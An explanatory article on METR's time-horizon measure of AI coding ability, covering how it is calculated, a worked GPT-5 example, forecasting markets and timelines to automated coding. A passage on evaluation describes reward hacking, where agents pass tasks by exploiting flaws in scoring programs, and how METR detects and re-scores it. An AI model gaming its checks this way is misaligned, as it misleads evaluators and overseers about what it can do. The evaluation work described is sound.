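# METR's task-completion time horizon as a target for AI coding forecasts

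## What does a time horizon measure, and how is it calculated?

The task-completion time horizon measures what an AI system can do in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which its fitted success rate is 50 percent. For example, METR estimates that a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

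METR applies the measure mainly to software work and plots each result against the model's release date. The first paper put OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at about two seconds. By March 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, in a note on its modelling assumptions (METR 2026). Forecasters now use surveys, prediction markets and models of AI timelines to predict when the time horizon will pass some threshold, or how fast it will double.

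### Agents, benchmarks and the choice of human time

A language model on its own produces text. To make it act, engineers put it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model a task, then repeatedly runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model and scaffold together make an AI agent. In the basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models, the model wrote one command at a time, either Python code or an instruction to the operating system, until it submitted an answer or used up its allowance.

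Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1, struggled with tools in that arrangement, so METR gave them different scaffolds. Triframe, the scaffold for o1, has the model draft a plan and then propose six commands, three based on the plan and three not. The model scores each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the best average. A time horizon therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, though people usually quote it for the model alone.

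A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, runs benchmarks of autonomy, which measure what an agent can finish without human help. Beth Barnes founded the organisation in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *METR*, and it is based in Berkeley, California. METR did some of the evaluations listed in its *Evaluation reports* in partnership with developers, including OpenAI for GPT-5. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access to models and the computing allowance to run them.

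Kwa and colleagues saw three practical problems with existing benchmarks. Many consist of artificial tasks. Benchmark makers often choose tasks because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people. Each benchmark also saturates quickly, meaning that the best models soon solve most of it and their scores no longer distinguish them. As a result, no single benchmark gives a meaningful score to both GPT-2 and a model released six years later, and there is no way to compare 71 percent on one benchmark with 12 percent on another.

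Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts a three-second task and an eight-hour task on the same scale, and that scale has a meaning outside the test. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea to the researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed rating a general AI by the length of time over which it could outperform most human experts. METR turned the idea into a measurement.

The scale works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. This isn't true of every task, since a computer can multiply large numbers instantly but may fail at something a child does without thinking. The relation held rather well on METR's tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in average success rates. According to METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the models of early 2025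 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take over about four hours. The post's explanation is that agents seemed to lack the ability to string many actions together more than they lacked the knowledge for any single step.

### From timed people to pass rates

To calculate a time horizon, METR first pays baseliners, who are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, to attempt timed tasks. A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where METR has no usable timing. The first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, ranging from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to work such as speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips, which takes a programmer eight hours.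 In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in a version called TH1.1. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on longer and harder tasks, called TH2.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff evaluate a model. They first try it on a small development set, separate from the main task suite, to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as trouble with a tool's format. Then they start six independent runs on every task in the main suite (the 2025 paper used about eight). In each run, the agent works step by step until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text developers use to meter a model's use. The thousand or so runs should in theory take a day, but machines break and some tasks need repair, so the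 whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR spends some of that time looking for cheating. An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the records with language models, keywords and human readers. Several reviewers then decide which of the flagged runs to re-score.

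These decisions can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The second figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its task suite reliable. Still, one scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than twenty, so it is worth checking how METR treated suspect runs before comparing two models.

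METR counts every run as either a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For most of these tasks, the threshold is the target that the baseliners had to reach. For the research-engineering tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, where people had eight hours to do as well as they could, the threshold is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

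METR then weights the tasks, because some are near-copies of one another. For example, an agent that can build a three-by-three crossword can probably build a five-by-five one. METR groups such tasks into families and gives each task in a family of size n a weight of 1/√n. A task that is alone in its family counts fully. In a family of nine, each task counts one third, so the family as a whole counts as three tasks. This is a compromise between counting the family as nine independent tasks and counting it as one.

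### The logistic curve

What remains is a cloud of points, each with a human completion time and a success rate. METR draws through it a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formula is:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a human takes to complete it, and h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, in the same units as t. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, giving values near 1 for large positive numbers, near 0 for large negative numbers, and exactly 0.5 for zero. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so "reading off the 50 percent point" means finding this value of t.

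Base-2 logarithms make β easy to interpret, because each doubling of t lowers the number inside σ by β. This multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^(−β). METR's formula uses natural logarithms, which give the same curve but make β larger by a factor of 1/ln 2, about 1.44.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make a given model's observed passes and failures most probable, counting each task according to its weight. Until March 2026, its code also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

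The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Exam designers usually estimate each question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. Kwa and colleagues instead fix the difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of human completion time, and estimate only each agent's ability and slope. Ability is therefore expressed in minutes instead of on an abstract scale, and adding another model to the comparison does not change the horizons of the others.

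METR's calculation makes the strong assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption by fitting a flexible curve between human time and difficulty for AI, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much easier jump for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better.

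Because the fitted logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, better results on short tasks can lower a model's time horizon. METR demonstrated this on Claude Opus 4.6 by altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a trivial task, so a few careless failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and moves the crossing to a shorter length. The horizon is therefore an estimate from a model's results on all tasks, including short ones, rather than a direct count of successes on tasks of that length.

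METR calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for each horizon by resampling. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval, which is usually wide. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, added that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

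### A worked example: GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR put its 50 percent time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. When the report came out, the forum user tdo (2025) recorded in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80 percent time horizon was 25 minutes. This is the human completion time at which the fitted success rate is 80 percent.

Those two points determine the slope. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, x must be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes log₂(137/25), or about 2.45, doublings. The slope is therefore 1.386/2.45, or about 0.57 per doubling.

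Now take a task that needs eight hours, or 480 minutes, of a skilled person's time. It is log₂(480/137), or about 1.81, doublings longer than the horizon. Multiplying by 0.57 gives 1.03, with a minus sign because the task is longer than h. The predicted success rate is σ(−1.03) = 1/(1 + e^1.03) = 1/3.80, or about 26 percent. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the curve:

| Human completion time | Predicted success rate of GPT-5 |
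|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

GPT-5's predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp boundary between tasks it could do and tasks it could not. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by slightly more than 40 percent. The predicted rate is 86 percent for 15-minute tasks and 17 percent for 16-hour tasks, which are 64 times as long.

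All of these figures come from TH1. When METR re-ran GPT-5 on TH1.1, its horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes in that comparison to 214, which was still within the old confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. METR had added and revised tasks and changed the platform it ran them on, and it attributed most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance. With the slope held at 0.57, the longer horizon would raise GPT-5's predicted chance of success on an eight-hour task from 26 to 34 percent. The eight-hour prediction from TH1 was already weakly supported, since only 14 of its 170 tasks were that long.

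### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's observation that people often misinterpreted METR's original chart. The most common mistake is to read the horizon as the time an agent can keep working on its own. An agent that runs unattended for thirty hours does not necessarily have a thirty-hour horizon. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up, so an agent with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task in a few hours. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary with the company that hosts the model and with the agent's set-up.

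The time horizon measures serial labour, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so many small tasks do not add up to a long one. In METR's example, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one without communicating. Searching a ten-million-word text for one sentence is not a long task for the same reason. METR wants tasks that form a single coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

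The 50 percent in a time horizon is an average across tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon might solve half of all two-hour tasks every time and the other half never, or it might have a 50 percent chance on each one. Both cases produce the same average, so the fitted curve doesn't show which is true. METR examined GPT-5's individual runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and found a pattern between these two extremes. The agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

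This affects how much a user who can recognise a correct result gains from running the agent repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts would solve 97 percent of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, repeated attempts help only on the inconsistent third of tasks, so even many attempts would raise the share solved only from about a half to about two thirds.

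The time horizon is not the longest task a model can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way in its introduction before giving the logistic method correctly further down. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, yet o3 completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Models with long horizons also occasionally fail at tasks a person does in a minute.

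A time horizon of X hours does not mean that an AI can be given all work shorter than X hours. Half the attempts at tasks of that length fail, and Kwa points out that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, especially where errors are serious and hard to spot. He also warns against assuming that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work automated. An agent that needs human help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes a person longer to fix.

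## How do forecasting questions use the time horizon?

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, runs a yearly survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. The 2025 survey asked about scores on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. On that benchmark, the median forecast was 88 percent and the best model reached 80.9 percent, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the results. Some respondents guessed close to the maximum because they reasoned that benchmarks saturate fast once scores start climbing. Contest ratings have a related problem, because they rank a model against human programmers and lose their meaning once no human can beat it.

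AI Digest included a question about the time horizon in the 2026 survey. Forecasters can extend a trend that goes back to 2019, and the unit makes sense to someone who has never seen the tasks. The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but in practice the task suite limits what METR can measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

### What the questions ask

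The simplest questions ask how high the record will be on a given date. One example is *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The answer is the record 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year, "as measured by METR", regardless of which model set it. Traders can bet on 18 thresholds between 6 and 50 hours, and every threshold that the record exceeds resolves yes. An 11-hour record would therefore resolve the 6-, 8- and 10-hour thresholds yes.

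Because the question specifies "as measured by METR", a trader is betting partly on AI progress and partly on which models METR evaluates. METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* allows for some of METR's publication delay by staying open for two months after 31 August 2026, its cutoff for model releases. Its creator calculated the doubling time each answer implied, starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2.28 hours in August 2025. The table lists these doubling times alongside the traders' odds in early 2026 and the odds Manifold showed in September 2025.

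| Best 50 percent time horizon | Implied doubling time | Odds, September 2025 | Odds, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | Over 9 months | 18% | 4% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 7 to 9 months | 12% | 8% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 5.3 to 7 months | 22% | 32% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 4.5 to 5.3 months | 17% | 36% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 3.7 to 4.5 months | 19% | 16% |
| 24 hours or more | Under 3.7 months | 11% | 5% |

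In September the traders had little idea which trend to extend. A few months later they had largely dropped the old seven-month doubling time, but had become more doubtful of the fastest growth.

The record on a given date can depend on a single noisy measurement, so other questions are about the growth rate. AI Digest's 2026 survey includes a question on the doubling time, which Manifold reuses in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* Only models that set a new record at release count. At each such release, the calculation fits a straight line by ordinary least squares to the logarithm of the horizon against the date in days, using all the record-setting models from the previous 12 months. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope, converted to months. One trader calculated that if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the fit would have used seven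 models and given a doubling time of 3.7 months.

The line is fitted to every record, so the doubling time depends on the path as well as the end point. Suppose five record models arrive three months apart, the first with a horizon of 5 hours and the last with 20. If growth is steady, the three in between have horizons of about 7, 10 and 14 hours, and the fit gives a doubling time of 6 months. If they reach only 5.5, 6 and 6.5 hours before a late jump to 20, the doubling time is 7.1 months. If they reach 5.2, 10 and 19 hours, it is 5.1 months. The final record is the same in all three cases, but each doubling time falls in a different answer range on the market.

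The survey's rules also allow the AI to use tools and scaffolds, but not a program that grades many attempts and keeps the best one, because human engineers don't have automatic grading. Running the AI must cost no more than paying people for the same work. The human cost is estimated by ranking the tasks by what they would cost in wages. If the AI solved 70 percent of them, for example, the estimate is the total cost of the cheapest 70 percent, plus the cost of the most expensive task in that group for each unsolved task. The question moves to a new task suite if METR releases a clear successor of comparable difficulty. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the research group AI Futures Project, makes the final ruling.

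A growth question is much more volatile over a shorter window. Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* asked whether growth would slow to that pace for at least four months before 2026. Manifold traders put the chance at 84 percent in October 2025 and later at 18 percent. Only a few models set records in any four months, so one release can reverse the answer.

Manifold also had a question about sudden jumps in ability. It would resolve yes if the first model with a two-hour horizon came less than a year after the first with a 30-minute horizon. The question originally used ranges of 15 to 60 minutes and 1 to 4 hours, but the creator later replaced each range with its geometric mean so that the question could be resolved using METR's figures. By September 2025, the creator was planning to resolve it yes.

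In another kind of question, forecasters predict when models will reach a fixed level of ability. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked when a model would achieve 80 percent success on software tasks requiring "8 hours or more" of human expert effort, as measured by METR's time horizon. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Read literally, "8 hours or more" would be stricter than an 80 percent time horizon of 8 hours, which requires only a fitted success rate of 80 percent on 8-hour tasks, but the Institute treats the two as the same.

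Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* (2025) uses the same threshold but requires a Google model of about the scale of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This excludes gains from building bigger models and leaves those from better methods and data. Only one person had forecast on it, with a median of July 2029, so it is more useful as an example of question wording than as evidence about timing.

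### Forecasts for 2026 and what happened

In late 2025 the longest horizon METR had published was 2 hours 42 minutes. Nikola Jurkovic, a METR researcher, informally asked colleagues how long the 50 percent time horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68 percent chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29 percent chance that it would pass 32 hours, according to results that traders shared on Manifold. Interpolating between those two answers gives even odds of passing about 22 hours. Reaching that length would take three doublings in a little over a year, so their forecast implied a doubling time much closer to four months than seven.

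Twelve people answered the poll's question about 16 hours and ten answered the one about 32 hours. Only about half of them were technical researchers. Jurkovic thought the respondents might expect slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole. The forecasts also assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable number, and the respondents gave the question only about a 60 percent chance of resolving unambiguously.

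Ajeya Cotra, who came third among 421 forecasters in AI Digest's 2025 survey and now works at METR, published a similar forecast on 14 January 2026. Its median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Cotra (2026) explained the reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend implied somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster.

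On 20 February, METR published a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That covered 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings needed to get from Opus 4.5's horizon to 24 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours on the kind of tasks in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it.

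That is a large revision to make on the basis of a single model, particularly one whose confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and also looked at individual tasks. The suite had 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform, which would have taken a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, so they may overstate what the agents can do, but they still made a 24-hour limit at the end of the year look low.

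Cotra also doubted whether the measure would stay meaningful at that length. Several people can't usefully debug one failing test together, but they can divide a month of software work much more easily, and most projects that take years may be made up of many shorter ones. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continued progress on a project of any size, with some managing others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since someone has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

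Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were close to Cotra's January view. In early 2026 they gave a 53 percent chance that the record time horizon would pass 20 hours by the end of the year, 34 percent that it would pass 24, and 14 percent that it would pass 40. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because traders could see the METR staff poll and everyone was extrapolating from the same few data points.

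The Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April, when Opus 4.6's result was already available, asking what the longest 80 percent time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two.

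The experts' answer implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. This matches the long-run rate in METR's first paper, a rate that newer data had already called into question. Their answer about the 8-hour threshold implies an even slower pace. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only another 1.2 doublings, yet the median expert expected to reach 8 hours in 2030, at least three years after the end of 2026. The medians of two questions need not form one consistent forecast, but together they suggest that many experts either expected a sharp slowdown or had not worked out what the trend implied.

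By November there was a longer set of tasks to measure against, and Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on the 20th. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

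If a work week is 40 hours, the record time horizon had reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. It had also passed 32 hours, a mark METR's staff had given a 29 percent chance. It was still well short of Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours. Any comparison with the old suite is rough because of the new tasks.

Forecasts of the growth rate were more accurate. Sometime after Opus 4.6 came out, Manifold traders put a 70 percent probability on a doubling time under 4.5 months, including 17 percent on 3.5 to 4 months, where the reported figure falls. The survey's own calculation could still give a different figure. TH1.1 raised the horizons of late-2025 models, which makes growth during 2026 look slower. One trader estimated that a three-month doubling time would require a record horizon of about 85 hours by late November.

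The level of the time horizon is harder to forecast because small errors in the growth rate compound. Starting from five hours, the record would reach 26 hours after a year if it doubled every 5 months, and 50 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. A forecaster who predicted the slower rate when the faster one occurred would be off by about six weeks on the doubling time and would underestimate the record by almost half.

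Some expectations have been too high. In August 2025, the forum user ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, at arguments that heavier training on checkable programming tasks could bring very fast progress that year. Such progress might have meant a 50 percent time horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's had just been measured at 2 hours 17 minutes. The post concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps.

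### From horizons to dates for automated coding

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the forecasts behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), used the time horizon to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* defined this as an AI that can do all the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for every human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget.

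The model started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of working time, while Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that the upper figure came from doubt about METR's tasks. Lifland thought the ability to do a few months of real work might be enough, but that an AI might need a horizon of centuries on METR's suite before it had that ability.

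Lifland and Jurkovic also had to decide whether doublings of the time horizon would speed up. The AI Futures Project argues that people carry out long projects with a limited set of general skills, such as planning, keeping records and learning as they go. Once an AI has these, going from one year to 100,000 years should take fewer new skills than going from a second to a day, although the two increases are similar in proportion. Lifland gave a speed-up a 45 percent chance and Jurkovic 40 percent. In the model runs with a speed-up, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

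The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 4.5n months. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, n doublings take 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 45. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

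| Required 80 percent time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| No finite limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Counting from March 2025, the cases with a finite required horizon give dates from August 2027 to April 2031. With a constant doubling time, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic over the required horizon changes the forecast date by 28 months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, it changes the date by only eight months, and even an unlimited horizon arrives by the end of 2028. The forecast therefore depends heavily on an assumption about doubling times that the data then available could barely test.

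The full model drew its inputs from probability distributions. It added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better AI systems internally than the ones they release, and accounted for AI speeding up research in the meantime. Both forecasters' medians were in 2027. After criticism, Lifland revised the model in May 2025, and its median moved to 2029.

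The group's next model, from December 2025, forecast a slightly different milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's switch to TH1.1 and its result for Opus 4.6 led Lifland to cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, to cut it to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80 percent time horizon from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

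The group had one check that did not depend on choosing a required horizon. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, later revised to 75 percent. In April the group still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation.

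By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. People also disagreed strongly about whether growth in the horizon would accelerate, so they reached very different dates from the same data.

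Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. The required uplift is much easier to reason about than a time horizon of one year or ten, because it describes what the AI does for the company.

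The weak part of this forecast is its starting value for uplift. A METR study found uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic employees estimated it at about 4. With the same doubling time, reaching the threshold would take 33 months from 1.2 and 13 months from 4.

The group's other new method related the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the general capability of its models, then estimated the revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe but depends on much besides coding, including prices and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The group kept the time horizon as a third method because it is easier to measure than uplift and more closely tied to coding than revenue. All three methods gave similar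 dates. After their own adjustments, the forecasters' medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based their November forecast on trends in the quality of AI's research judgement, in employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. They did not extrapolate the time horizon directly. All the forecasters now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

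The group's main evidence still came from METR, but was a different kind of measurement. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The group converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even its most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

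Speed-up is closer than a time horizon to what these forecasters want to know, but it is harder for outsiders to check. METR publishes the code and raw data behind its horizons. For the speed-up estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation even for the people who saw it.

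## How much does the result depend on human completion times?

METR's public data list one human completion time for each task. That time may be an average over a few people, the time someone took while checking that the task worked, or an expert's guess, but the horizon calculation treats it as exact. Errors in these times can shift a model's time horizon by a factor of two or more. They change the doubling time much less, unless the errors grow or shrink with the length of the task.

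### How METR times a task

METR's baseliners are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, and those who attempt software tasks have more. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The same program scores people and agents.

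METR's March 2025 paper used just over 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. About 250 were on SWAA (software atomic actions), a set of 66 single-step tasks that each take under a minute, and people got nearly all of those right. The other 558 attempts took almost all the time, averaging about four and a half hours each, and only 286 of them succeeded. They covered RE-Bench's seven research-engineering tasks and 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems.

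METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, so the uncertainty for those seven tasks is mostly about which score should count as a success. For most other tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2 hours 31 minutes, while the ordinary average is 3 hours 40 minutes. The geometric mean suits a measure based on doublings, because a person who takes twice as long as usual and a person who takes half as long cancel out. One very slow person also affects it less than the ordinary average.

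METR leaves out failed human attempts because they have no completion time. Someone who gives up after three hours might have needed four hours to finish, or forty. Counting a wrong answer submitted after ten minutes would make a hard task look short.

About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR had no valid baseliner timing for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (about 66), often because too few baseliners succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead. Some of these values are estimates and others are times from quality checks. For TH1, METR confirmed that each task was possible by making sure at least one person had completed it. It excluded many of those attempts from the baselines because its own staff had made them or because the method was different.

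### Why some errors leave the doubling time alone

Suppose METR's baseliners were all slow, so that every recorded time is too long by the same factor c. The logistic curve depends on the human time t only through log₂ t, and log₂(ct) = log₂ c + log₂ t, so every task moves right by log₂ c on the logarithmic scale. The curve moves with them, and its slope and the success rate it predicts for each task don't change. The only change is that the model's horizon h becomes ch.

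Multiplying every horizon by a constant c adds log₂ c to each point on the logarithmic plot, which shifts the fitted trend line vertically without changing its slope.

An error in the human times that depends on task length changes the slope of the trend line. The table shows the horizons METR would report under different errors for two hypothetical models released a year apart, with true horizons of one hour and eight hours.

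| Error in the recorded human times | Earlier model's horizon | Later model's horizon | Doublings in the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 | 4 months |
| All 2.3 times too long | 2.3 hours | 18.4 hours | 3 | 4 months |
| Right at one hour, then 10 percent too short for each doubling of length | 1 hour | 5.8 hours | 2.5 | 4.7 months |
| Right at one hour, then 10 percent too long for each doubling of length | 1 hour | 10.6 hours | 3.4 | 3.5 months |

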